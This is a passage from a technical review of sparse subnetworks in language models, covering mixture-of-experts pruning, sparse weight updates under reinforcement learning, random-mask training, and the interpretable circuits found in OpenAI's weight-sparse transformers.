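The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, dividing 20 dimensions among 20 experts leaves one each, which has room for very few features however the network arranges them, while experts in a language model are far wider. Second, the way Chaudhari and colleagues count features per dimension may exaggerate the trend. Their formula divides by the number of active experts, which is right if each expert's weight in the average is its chance of running. But they also describe that weight as the average gate, and gates already add up to 1. If they used gates, the count would be too low by a factor of two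 in the network with 10 experts and five in the one with 20. The lower count in the network with 4 experts doesn't have this problem, because that network used only one expert at a time.

Even a clear reduction in superposition would not make individual units interpretable. Chaudhari and colleagues call a feature "monosemantic" when it overlaps little with other features, but its direction can still span several units. In a language model, all the experts also write to the same residual stream, where features from different experts can interfere again. Their result makes it plausible that mixtures are easier to interpret, but it comes from networks that only copy their input.

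Two projects cited by Chaudhari and colleagues redesigned the experts to encourage this. MoE-X uses wide experts with ReLU units and a router that takes sparsity into account, while Monet uses very many experts so that people can edit the model's abilities by switching experts on or off. Researchers have therefore studied representations in mixtures, but such designs provide little evidence about what the experts in an ordinary trillion-parameter model have learned.

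### Removing half the experts from a trillion-parameter model

Because every expert has to stay in memory, engineers want to know which ones a model can do without. Lasby and colleagues developed a method called REAP, which runs calibration text through the model and gives each expert the score

$$
S_j=\frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x\in X_j}g_j(x)\,\lVert E_j(x)\rVert ,
$$

where $X_j$ is the set of tokens that the router sent to expert $j$. The score is the average size of the expert's contribution when it is active. REAP removes the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, and the router then chooses from those that remain.

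REAP averages an expert's contribution over only the tokens it runs on, so it is less likely to remove experts just because they are rarely used. Suppose one expert runs on 10% of tokens and contributes 0.2 each time, while another runs on 0.1% and contributes 2. Over 1,000 tokens, their total contributions are 20 and 2. A method based on totals would remove the second expert, but REAP would remove the first. This protects an expert with a rare but important function if the calibration text includes some of the tokens it handles.

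Lasby and colleagues tested REAP on models with 20 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Removing half the experts from Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2 reduced coding accuracy by at most 2%. Researchers have therefore found working subnetworks in models much larger than OPT-175B and BLOOM-176B, though by removing whole experts rather than single weights.

A good score on code does not measure what the model lost on other tasks. A programming model might keep its skill because the removed experts handled other subjects, or because any half of the experts would be enough. The second explanation is less likely because REAP did better than other methods of choosing which experts to remove, especially when removing half.

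#### Pruning or merging

One can merge similar experts by averaging their weights instead of deleting experts. Lasby and colleagues found that deleting experts worked better than merging them when the model had to write code, solve mathematics problems or produce other long answers. Earlier studies had found merging better, but they mostly tested models on perplexity and multiple-choice questions.

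Their explanation is that merging takes away some of the router's control. Suppose the router normally combines experts $i$ and $j$, and $r(x)$ is the share that goes to $i$. The merged expert uses a fixed mixture with share $\alpha$ for every token. If $f_i$ and $f_j$ are the experts' outputs, the resulting error is

$$
\mathbb{E}\Big[(g_i+g_j)^2\,(r-\alpha)^2\,\lVert f_i-f_j\rVert^2\Big].
$$

No single $\alpha$ makes this zero if the router varies the mixture and the experts differ. For example, if $r$ is 0.9 on half of the tokens and 0.1 on the rest, the best fixed share is 0.5. With gates that add up to 1, the error is then 0.16 times the squared difference between the experts.

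This argument alone doesn't show that pruning is better, so the stronger evidence for pruning is experimental. If one deletes expert $j$ in the same example and gives its whole share to $i$, the error is 0.41 times the squared difference. This kind of deletion is a mixture with $\alpha=1$, so it can't beat the best fixed mixture. Lasby and colleagues acknowledge that neither method is always better. They expect pruning to do better in models that combine many experts with small gates, because removing one expert then changes little. They also assume in their formula that averaging two experts' weights averages their outputs, which is generally untrue of nonlinear networks.

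*Prune, Don't Merge* (2026) compares REAP with a newer merging method, REAM, on multilingual tasks. REAM groups similar experts around the most important ones without adding their gates together, which avoids part of the problem that Lasby and colleagues describe. A fair comparison also requires the same kind of calibration for both methods. REAM's original evaluation calibrated REAP in a single pass, while *Prune, Don't Merge* calibrates each layer on the outputs of the layers it has already compressed.

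Pruning is also better than merging for interpretation because the surviving experts keep their original weights, as with Wanda, while merging creates experts that the original model never had. In the plots of expert outputs, the surviving experts stayed in place after pruning, while merged experts moved towards the centre, most visibly in late layers. The survivors stayed in place largely because pruning left them unchanged. This does not show that the whole model still represents its input in the same way, because each token that used a removed expert now gets a different combination of outputs.

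### Inactive units in ordinary transformers

Activation sparsity gives a dense transformer a different subnetwork for each token, without a router. Many newer models replace the ReLU with a smoother function. One common choice multiplies a number by its sigmoid, which turns −2 into −0.24, whereas the ReLU turns it into 0. Making such a model sparse requires setting small activations to zero, which introduces some error. Szatkowski and colleagues found that larger models tolerate this error better.

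*Q-Sparse* (2024) gives a scaling law for sparsely activated models that points the same way. For a model with $N$ parameters and activation sparsity $S$, the loss is

$$
L(N,S)=E+\frac{A(S)}{N^{\alpha}},\qquad A(S)=B+C\exp\Big(\frac{\beta}{1-S}\Big).
$$

Here $N$ is the total number of parameters, including those inactive for a given token. The exponent in $A(S)$ is $\beta$ for a dense model, $2\beta$ at 50% sparsity and $10\beta$ at 90%, so the loss rises slowly at first and then steeply as sparsity increases. The gap in loss between a sparse and a dense model of the same size is $(A(S)-A(0))/N^{\alpha}$, which shrinks as the model grows. If the law continues to hold, most units in very large models could be inactive with little increase in loss.

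Activation sparsity is harder to turn into speed than expert routing is. A model usually has to use all of a unit's incoming weights to determine whether the unit is inactive, so it can skip only the outgoing ones. A router selects experts before they run, so the model can skip all the weights of the others.

The scaling law in *Q-Sparse* concerns loss, but other researchers have examined what the active units represent. Arora and colleagues found that MLP units can be as sparse a basis for features as SAEs, which suggests that the set of active units is informative in some language models. Where features share units, however, this set is only a starting point for interpretation.

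## Subnetworks changed by fine-tuning, 2023 to 2026

Lottery tickets and pruned models run with many of their weights switched off. Some researchers also use the word "subnetwork" for the weights that change when someone fine-tunes a trained model. In that case, every weight stays in use. If fine-tuning turns the weights $\theta^0$ into $\theta^1$, the mask $m$ has a one wherever the two differ, and

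$$
\theta^1=\theta^0+m\odot(\theta^1-\theta^0).
$$

The mask of changed weights can be very sparse while the model stays dense. For example, if a unit has weights 0.9, −0.1 and 0.4, and fine-tuning changes only the second, to −0.2, the unit's sum on the input (1, 2, 1) falls from 1.1 to 0.9. The changed weight alone would give −0.4. This kind of subnetwork is a list of edits to a model, and nobody expects it to do a task by itself.

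The changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights might show where the model stores a new skill. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, an early search for the part of a fine-tuned model that holds what it learned for one task, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) called this problem skill localisation. A simple way to test a proposed location is to copy only the changes found there into the original model. If the model then has the skill, those changes are enough to produce it, but a quite different set might also have been enough.

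### Sparse changes in reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers. Reinforcement learning instead makes answers, usually written by the model itself, more likely if they score well. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared ten published models before and after reinforcement learning. The comparison covered seven algorithms, including DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

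In the paper's main comparison, 68.5% to 96.0% of the weights stayed the same, and the paper describes the changed part as 5% to 30% of a model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% of the weights unchanged.

The largest model examined was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters. After more than 8,000 training steps, 86.0% of its weights were unchanged. Researchers could study a model this large because comparing two published sets of weights requires no training.

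Fine-tuning changed a similar share of the weights in nearly every weight matrix, although the normalisation parameters hardly changed. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of the matrices of changes in four models and found that it was over 99% of the maximum. A low-rank matrix is a combination of a few simple patterns, so these changes were sparse but not simple in that sense.

"Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models" attributes the sparsity of weight changes mainly to training on text the model was already likely to produce. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own successful answers left 91.2% of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar text left about 7% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model's predictions had almost no effect on sparsity.

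### Training the changed weights alone

Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated the training from the start, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. With DPO, average accuracy on five tests was 41.9%, compared with 40.3% after full training. With PRIME, an algorithm that also rewards the steps of a solution, accuracy on a set of mathematics problems was 72.2%, compared with 69.8%.

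They also claim that restricted and full training lead to nearly the same model. The two resulting models matched in 94.0% of their weights with DPO and 90.5% with PRIME. When they ignored differences of up to 0.0001, all the weights matched.

Most of this agreement is automatic, because the weights outside the mask were frozen in one run and ended up unchanged in the other. In the published PRIME model, 77% of the weights were unchanged. If the mask in this experiment was similar, those weights account for 77 of the 90.5 percentage points, and only about 59% of the weights that could move matched (13.5 of the remaining 23 percentage points).

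The perfect match at the looser tolerance of 0.0001 may not mean much either. The learning rate was 0.0000005, and Adam, the usual training algorithm for language models, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step. A weight would need about 200 steps in the same direction to move 0.0001, so many weights might match at that tolerance even between the models before and after training.

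The accuracy results are more convincing, but without a control they don't show that the changed weights were special. That would require training a random set of weights of the same size and getting a worse model.

### Changes too small to appear in the saved model

Reinforcement learning usually makes very small changes to weights, and the format in which models store weights can hide them. This format, bfloat16, records a number's magnitude as a power of two and adds only seven binary digits of detail. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, give the distance between neighbouring stored values near a weight $w$ as

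$$
u(w)=2^{\lfloor\log_2|w|\rfloor-7}.
$$

A weight of 0.01 lies between $2^{-7}$ and $2^{-6}$, where storable values are $2^{-14}$, or about 0.00006, apart. Rounding cancels any change smaller than half that gap, about 0.00003. With a learning rate of 0.000001, which is common in reinforcement learning, the weight must move in the same direction for about 30 steps before the stored value changes. Near a weight of 0.0001, storable values are only about 0.0000005 apart, so a single step is enough.

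Training programs usually keep a second copy of the weights in float32, a more precise format in which small changes can accumulate, and round it to bfloat16 whenever the model runs. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how often this rounding hides changes in models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. At each step, training computed a change for about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) describes the same contrast between nearly dense changes in float32 and sparse ones in bfloat16.

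These percentages are for single steps. Over a whole run, many weights drift far enough to reach the next stored value, so more weights differ between the first and last versions.

Weight changes that are individually too small to appear after rounding can have a large combined effect. Gao and Gao trained Qwen3-1.7B, a model with 1.7 billion parameters, on puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. After one step, the float32 version solved 84% of 64 test puzzles, up from 17%. The rounded version solved only 19% after three steps. A mask made from the rounded weights at that point would have missed the many small changes behind the improvement.

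### Counting the changes again

Mukherjee and colleagues counted two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance is unreliable because the spacing between storable values depends on the size of the weight. A weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 counts as unchanged under this tolerance, even though more than 100 storable values lie between the two.

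The original paper's appendix includes counts with stricter tolerances. The table shows the percentage of unchanged weights in five of its models.

| Model after reinforcement learning | Tolerance of 0.00001 | Tolerance of 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B (KTO) | 96.0 | 71.8 |
| Tulu 3 70B (DPO) | 95.2 | 87.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B (DPO) | 81.4 | 76.0 |
| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B | 80.8 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 68.5 | 68.1 |

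Under the stricter rule, training changed between 12% and 48% of the weights in these models. Zhu and colleagues used a test equivalent to exact equality in bfloat16 on a different set of models, and found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left 0.6% to 19% unchanged. Reinforcement learning therefore still changes fewer weights than supervised fine-tuning, but in some models the supposedly small subnetwork it changes contains most of the weights.

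Zhu and colleagues tested whether rounding produced the sparsity by raising the learning rate, so that more changes would be large enough to store. The sparsity largely disappeared. They cite a similar result from Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), who found that the sparsity mostly disappeared when the weights were in float32, although the models did no better on their tasks.

The learning rate may also explain part of the contrast with supervised fine-tuning. Miahi and Belilovsky point out that reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates because large changes make it unstable. In their experiments, training broke down at rates above about 0.000005.

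Zhu and colleagues nevertheless argue that rounding is only part of the cause. The training program they examined accumulates changes in float32, so a weight that training keeps pushing in one direction should eventually show a change. They think that reinforcement learning consistently changes some weights more than others and that rounding exaggerates the difference. If so, correcting for rounding would still leave a pattern in where the changes occur.

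### Where the changes occur

Different training runs tend to change the same weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained a model twice with different random seeds, and each run changed 36.7% of the weights. About 60.5% of the weights changed in one run also changed in the other, against 36.7% expected by chance. They also compared a DPO run with a PRIME run on different data. Of the weights that DPO changed, 59.1% also changed under PRIME, against 23.0% expected by chance.

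Zhu and colleagues compared five runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, each trained on different data. They measured the Jaccard overlap between runs, which is the number of weights that changed in both runs divided by the number that changed in at least one. In the block they report in detail, the overlap ranged from 0.55 to 0.60 across the weight matrices, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows and columns.

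However, these chance levels assume that every weight is equally likely to change. Zhu and colleagues found that small weights changed more often than others, as rounding would predict. Suppose half of a model's weights each have a 66% chance of changing in any run, and the other half have a 7% chance. A run then changes 36.5% of all the weights on average, and two independent runs share

$$
\frac{0.5\times0.66^2+0.5\times0.07^2}{0.365}\approx 60\%
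$$

of their changes. That is almost exactly the overlap between the two seeds, yet nothing in the calculation refers to the task. A better baseline would use random masks that match the real ones in the sizes of the weights and in their rows and columns.

Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues shows that a weight's position may mean little by itself. They rotated weight matrices in two attention layers of a 4-billion-parameter model so that the rotations cancelled out, changing individual weights but not the model's outputs. They also reordered the attention heads in one of these layers. After reinforcement learning, the changes in the two layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run only as much as expected by chance. The overlap remained high in the other layers.

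They see this as strong evidence that the structure of the trained weights determines where changes occur. It also means that two models with identical initial behaviour can change in different places under the same kind of training, because the positions depend on how the weights express a function and not only on the function itself.

### Random masks that work as well as full training

Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026), in *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, chose 1% of a model's weights at random, froze the rest and applied reinforcement learning. This training should fail if only the weights that normally change can hold a new skill. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems and on sorting names alphabetically, both of which a program can mark.

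Nearly all of the 20 random masks tested matched or exceeded full training. Results stayed close to full training with as few as 0.05% of the weights trained, but became much worse around 0.01%, which is about 49,000 weights in the smaller model and 150,000 in the larger one. Training a random 1% of the weights worked better than training the same number from only the first or last layer.

Adewuyi and colleagues conclude that a trained model contains many subnetworks that are each sufficient for reinforcement learning. They call this the Multiple Ticket Hypothesis, after the lottery ticket hypothesis. These subnetworks don't have to work alone, because the other 99% of the weights are frozen and still contribute what the model learned before. Removing weights at random is far more harmful than freezing them, as the random masks in BERT showed.

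The successful masks had almost nothing in common. Two random masks that each cover 1% of the weights should share 1% of 1%, or 0.01% of the model, so their expected Jaccard overlap is

$$
\frac{0.01\times0.01}{0.01+0.01-0.01\times0.01}=\frac{0.0001}{0.0199}\approx0.005.
$$

The measured overlap was also about 0.005, as expected for random masks. The important result is that training succeeded with so many of them.

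#### Larger steps for fewer weights

Training 1% of the weights required a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 times the rate for full training. A rough calculation explains why. If Adam moves every trained weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the loss, a small step lowers the loss by about

$$
\eta\sum_i|g_i|,
$$

where $g_i$ is how sensitive the loss is to weight $i$ and the sum covers the weights in the mask. A random 1% of the weights contributes about 1% of the full sum, so the learning rate must be 100 times higher to get the same improvement. For masks with 0.1% of the weights, the rate was 0.001, which fits the same rule.

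The rule assumes that the effects of individual changes add up, which becomes less accurate as the steps grow. This could be one reason very small masks fail. Adewuyi and colleagues also saw training collapse more often with sparse masks.

The higher learning rate also removes most of the rounding problem. A step of 0.0001 is large enough to change the stored value of a weight of 0.01, so training with a random mask can visibly change weights that would have appeared unchanged in full training.

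### An explanation based on a few important directions

Adewuyi and colleagues offer a more general explanation. For a small change $\Delta$ to the weights, the difference between the model's old and new predictions is approximately

$$
D\approx\tfrac12\,\Delta^{\top}F\,\Delta,
$$

where $F$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how sensitive the predictions are to each combination of weights. They make three assumptions:

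- Only a small number $r$ of directions in the space of weights have much effect on the predictions.
- Each of these directions is spread over many weights, with no single weight dominating.
- Each training step changes the predictions only slightly.

A mask then has to reproduce about $r$ numbers, one for each important direction, to approximate a step of full training. A random mask with $k$ weights has $k$ numbers to adjust, so almost any choice of weights should work if $k$ is sufficiently larger than $r$.

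To estimate $r$, the researchers saved the gradient at each of 150 steps while the 0.5-billion-parameter model learned to sort names. A gradient lists how sensitive the loss is to each weight. The 150 gradients had an effective rank of about 44, meaning about 44 directions accounted for most of their variation. This supports the idea that training on this task uses few directions, but 150 gradients can span at most 150 directions in any model.

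The estimate also doesn't explain where training fails. Results deteriorated with about 49,000 trainable weights, more than 1,000 times the effective rank. The theory allows some margin above $r$ but doesn't predict one this large. Adewuyi and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that directions are spread over many weights is hard to verify.

An effective rank of 44 can be compatible with the nearly full rank that Mukherjee and colleagues found, because ordinary rank counts every direction, however weak, and because one study measured gradients while the other measured total changes. Rounding may also have contributed to the difference, since setting scattered entries of a low-rank matrix to zero usually raises its rank.

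Random masks also work outside reinforcement learning. According to Adewuyi and colleagues, Xu and Zhang (2024) matched full supervised fine-tuning on language tasks by training a random 0.001% of the weights. In *Random Initialization of Gated Sparse Adapters*, Retault and Berreby (2025) taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model to recognise handwritten digits from rows of numbers. Selecting 3.46% of the possible changes by repeated pruning gave a result comparable to that of a random mask of the same size. The small steps of reinforcement learning therefore probably don't fully explain why random masks work.

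### What the location of a change can show

The sets of weights that full fine-tuning visibly changes overlap more than expected by chance, yet training only a random set of weights also works, even when these random sets barely overlap. These findings are compatible. Some weights, especially small ones, are more likely to change visibly in full fine-tuning, but apparently very many sets of weights can support the new behaviour when training is restricted to them.

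Repeated changes to the same weights are therefore weak evidence that a skill depends on those weights. They can show that a training method favours certain weights, but the same method may teach the skill just as well through others. The earlier experiment did not include random masks as a control. In the small Qwen models, training with random masks succeeded.

Some sets of weights are easier to train than others, even if no single set is necessary. Zhu and colleagues tried training only the half of the weights that contribute most to the strongest patterns in each matrix, and progress was slower than with any other mask they tried. Training about 70% of the weights, chosen to include small ones and avoid the dominant ones, closely followed full training. Retault and Berreby also cite a study in which masks chosen after full fine-tuning worked better than masks chosen from early gradients.

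The evidence for random masks in reinforcement learning is also narrow. Adewuyi and colleagues trained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters for only 100 to 150 steps, and they expect broader tasks to need more trainable weights. They compared the models' accuracy but not their internal activity, so two masks could have produced the same new representation through different weights, or two different ways of solving the same problems. Telling these apart would require comparing the trained models' activations on the same inputs.

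## Transformers trained with sparse weights so that people can read them, 2025

In a dense model, every unit connects to almost every channel (dimension) of the residual stream, which makes even small circuits hard to read. The circuit in CodeLlama had about a thousand connections, and each one joined whole components containing many weights. To avoid this, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers in which nearly all the weights end up at zero, so that each behaviour might use few enough connections for a person to follow. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the plan as giving a network many more neurons than usual but only a few dozen connections for each.

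Limiting connections should discourage superposition. A dense model can spread a concept over ten channels without needing extra weights, because each unit already has a weight for every channel. But if a unit can have only 30 connections, reading that concept uses a third of them. Training should therefore favour putting each concept on one channel or very few.

### A limit on nonzero weights

Most of the models have eight layers, a residual stream with 2,048 channels and a context of 256 tokens. Their training data was Python code generated by versions of GPT-4. About 10 billion tokens were especially simple and repetitive, and 25 billion were closer to ordinary Python. Some of the smaller experiments used only the simpler code.

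Each training step works as follows:

1. AdamW, a variant of the usual training algorithm, computes a small change for every weight, including those that are zero.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps the weights with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero.
3. The next step starts from the sparse matrix.

A zero weight stays nonzero after an update only if that single step makes it larger than the smallest surviving weight. If the smallest surviving weight is 0.01 and a step moves a zero weight to 0.001, that weight is reset to zero before the next step. This may be one reason Gao and colleagues think their method explores different masks less efficiently than it could.

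The model starts out dense, and the limit on the number of nonzero weights falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The limit also covers the biases (constants that a unit adds to its sum) and the token embeddings, and every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

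The models also have mild activation sparsity. At each point where a layer reads, computes or writes, the model keeps the quarter of the activations with the largest absolute values and sets the rest to zero. For a given level of ability, some activation sparsity made the circuits simpler, but too much made them more complex.

One part of the model stays dense, a table with a row and a column for each of the 2,048 tokens in the vocabulary. It adds a score for every possible next token based only on the current one. Its 4.2 million entries handle bigram predictions, so the sparse weights don't have to. Chang and Bergen's results suggest why this is useful, since the sparsest subnetworks they found in ordinary language models did little more than predict bigrams.

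### Finding the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways to continue a piece of Python code. The table shows six of the tasks.

| Task | Choice |
|---|---|
| Close a string | Single or double quote, to match the opening one |
| Close a list | One bracket or two, depending on the nesting |
| Use a variable | `.add` if it is a set, `+=` if it is a string |
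| Open a file | Read or write, judging by the file's name |
| Continue a loop | `in` for a "for" loop, a colon for a "while" loop |
| Choose a loop function | `enumerate` or `range`, depending on the number of loop variables |

For each task, the researchers searched the trained model for the smallest circuit of nodes and edges that could do it. A node is a neuron, one number in an attention head's query, key or value, or the point where a layer reads from or writes to one channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. A neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel therefore makes a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

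The search learns a number between −1 and 1 for each node and keeps the node if its number is positive. It mean-ablates the other nodes, replacing each one's activation with its average over the training text. The same mask applies to every prompt and token, so the result describes how the model does the task in general rather than how it handled one example.

The researchers set removed nodes to their average activations. They preferred this to a common form of resampling, which gives a removed node its value from a paired prompt with the opposite answer. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Resampling would leave that name in place even after the nodes that carry it were removed, so the search would miss part of the circuit.

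Each circuit had to reach an average loss of 0.15. A model gets this loss if it always gives the right answer a probability of 86%, since $-\ln 0.86\approx0.15$. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69. For each combination of model and task, Gao and colleagues ran 256 searches with different settings to reach the target reliably. They also rescaled the circuit's final scores because pruned models were often too confident or not confident enough, though they say it is unclear whether this step is justified in principle.

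### Smaller circuits and weaker models

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many edges as circuits in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. The ratio was similar for stricter and looser accuracy targets, and the sparse circuits could reach any target the researchers set with enough edges.

Part of this gap may come from how they measured size. The search removes nodes, not edges, so a circuit in a dense model keeps every weight between its remaining nodes. Ten channels and ten neurons have 100 edges between them in a dense model, even if only five of those edges matter. In a sparse model, the unneeded edges may not exist. Gao and colleagues say pruning edges directly would be ideal, and doing so in both models would make the comparison fairer.

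The researchers also tested whether the circuits are necessary. Ablating a circuit's nodes while leaving the rest of the model intact severely damaged performance on the task. This is evidence for the circuits' fidelity, because it suggests the full model relies on these nodes and has no equally good alternative.

Making the weights sparser simplified the circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues compared models with 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights and roughly 10 million to 1 billion weights in total. When they made a model wider without changing the number of nonzero weights, its predictions improved and its circuits shrank.

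A wider model helps because it has more places to put the same number of nonzero weights. Specifying the positions of 1 million nonzero weights takes about 4.7 million bits in a model with 10 million places and about 11.4 million bits in one with 1 billion. The larger model can therefore express more functions with the same number of connections. Each neuron also has fewer connections on average.

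Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, so a sparse model may not stay as readable if trained for as long as possible.

### Closing a string in nine connections

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day of one researcher's time on each. They removed leftover nodes by hand and checked their description of each node by changing its activation.

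The simplest circuit closes strings. In Python, a string that opens with a double quote has to close with one, and the same goes for single quotes. The circuit uses attention, in which each token has a query, a key and a value. The head compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, and copies more from the values of those that match well. The model closes a string in three steps:

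1. At the opening quote, two neurons in the first MLP layer set the values of two channels. One channel is positive for either kind of quote, so it detects quotes. The other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head in a later layer looks for the opening quote. It uses the first channel as its key and the second as its value.
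3. The head writes the type of quote to the last position. A positive number favours a closing double quote, and a negative number favours a single one.

Suppose the string has 20 tokens, and the match between query and key is 6 at the opening quote and 0 everywhere else. An attention head converts these scores into shares with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total. The opening quote gets a share of

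$$
\frac{e^6}{e^6+19}\approx 0.955 .
$$

If the second channel is 1 for a double quote and −1 for a single quote, the head writes about 0.955 or −0.955, and the words in the string hardly affect this value.

The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The query at the last token seems to be the same whatever the string contains, and fixing it at a constant for all the training text barely raised the loss. The two neurons and the parts of the attention head have 41 edges to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Because there are so few other connections, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could find this circuit by following the weights, without examples of the task.

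Some nodes seem to keep their meaning outside the task. Across the training text, the channel that receives the head's output is positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere. The researchers picked this example because it was clear, and say not all nodes stand for one thing so consistently.

### Counting brackets by taking an average

The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. A flat list such as `[5, 3, 11]` needs one, while the last row of a nested list needs two. The model uses a cruder method than counting opening brackets and subtracting closing ones.

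The embedding of an opening bracket sets three channels, which an attention head combines into a value of roughly 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for other tokens. The head's query is close to zero, so every token matches equally well and gets the same share of attention. If the context has $n$ tokens and $b$ of them are opening brackets, the head writes

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}v_i=\frac{b}{n}
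$$

to a channel that represents the depth of nesting. With 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives 0.1 and two give 0.2.

A second head applies a threshold to this number. It has an attention sink, an extra learned score that can take attention away from all the tokens. If the depth is low, the sink gets nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing, but if the depth is high, the head attends to the tokens and writes a signal for two closing brackets. As a simplified example, suppose there is a single token to attend to, its score is 100 times the depth, and the sink's score is 15. The threshold is then a depth of 0.15, where the two scores are equal. The token's share of the attention is $1/(1+e^{15-10})\approx0.7\%$ at a depth of 0.1 and $1/(1+e^{15-20})\approx99.3\%$ at 0.2.

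An average is an unreliable substitute for a count, and Gao and colleagues used this to predict two kinds of mistake. The first can occur when a comment before a flat list contains an unmatched bracket. If this brings the total to two brackets in 12 tokens, the average is 0.17, which is above the threshold in the example. The model did wrongly close such a list with two brackets.

The second mistake occurs when a nested list gets long. Two brackets in 10 tokens give a value of 0.2, but two in 40 give only 0.05, which is less than the value for a short flat list. The researchers tested lists with up to about 70 elements. As the lists grew, the value in the depth channel fell and the model began to predict one closing bracket instead of two. The full model and the pruned circuit both made this mistake, which is better evidence that the circuit matches the full model than a good score on the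 original task would be.

Dense models of similar ability also failed on long nested lists, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the weakness isn't unique to sparse models. The dense models may track brackets with the same average, but the shared failure doesn't prove it, because other methods could also get worse over long distances.

This circuit is less self-contained than the first. The simplified version has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but its channels have 283 edges to the rest of the model. The researchers also left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted parts duplicate what the circuit already does. For example, another attention layer writes a similar depth signal to the same channel. Deleting that signal raised the loss on the training text by 0.004 per token, but replacing it with a scaled copy of the first signal raised the loss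 by only 0.0007, so the second signal is mostly redundant.

### Remembering the type of a variable

The third circuit determines whether a variable named `current` is a set or a string, which depends on whether a much earlier line reads `current = set()` or `current = ""`. One attention head copies the variable's name to the token that shows its type, such as `set()`. When the name appears again, a second head attends to the earlier token that carries the same name and copies the type from it.

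The table compares the three circuits. The last column gives the researchers' opinion on whether someone could trace the circuit without examples of the task.

| Circuit | Edges from its main parts to the rest of the model | Traceable without examples? |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 41 | Probably |
| Counting brackets | 283, plus 1,217 from omitted parts | Probably not |
| Type of a variable | 100 | Perhaps not |

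OpenAI has publicly released the model with the bracket and variable circuits as *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, so other researchers can test the descriptions of those circuits.

### How the sparse models represent concepts

These circuits fit the expectation that a model with few connections keeps each concept on a few channels. Quote type and nesting depth, for example, each have a recognizable channel. The residual stream also became sparser as Gao and colleagues made the weights sparser, although the training rule doesn't directly limit activity there. Even randomly chosen nodes were somewhat interpretable. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later reported that many of the nonzero weights in such models can also be described simply.

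Some superposition remains. In more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though less so than in dense models. The researchers offer two explanations. The models may be too narrow, since they have thousands of channels, while a typical SAE has millions of features. Or a small amount of superposition may always be useful, in which case wider models would still have some.

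The models also store information in the size of an activation, so knowing when a channel is active isn't enough to understand it. The depth channel takes different values outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some attention keys grow steadily through the context, which lets a head favour recent tokens.

To test how much the size of an activation matters, Gao and colleagues allowed each node in a circuit only two values, a low one for activations below a threshold and a high one for those above it. Many tasks still worked, though the results varied a lot. Among models with the same number of nonzero weights, wider ones generally did better on this test and had smaller circuits. Models with more nonzero weights also did better on the test, but their circuits were larger. The model with the smallest circuits therefore doesn't necessarily have the simplest activations.

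It is less clear how far these results apply to dense models. The training rule pushes sparse models towards separate concepts, so finding separate concepts in them doesn't show that a dense model has the same ones. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models tend to predict the same tokens poorly, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models with different random seeds. That makes it plausible that the models learn similar things, but two models can predict the same tokens poorly for different reasons.

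### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model alongside a set of bridges, which translate between the two models' activations before every attention layer and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder $f_i$, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder $g_i$, which does the reverse.

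If $h_i^{\mathrm{d}}$ and $h_i^{\mathrm{s}}$ are the activations of the dense and sparse models at point $i$, the first loss term is

$$
\sum_i \Big[\mathrm{NMSE}\big(f_i(h_i^{\mathrm{d}}),\,h_i^{\mathrm{s}}\big)+\mathrm{NMSE}\big(g_i(h_i^{\mathrm{s}}),\,h_i^{\mathrm{d}}\big)\Big],
$$

where NMSE is the mean squared error divided by a measure of the target's size. This term rewards accurate translation in both directions.

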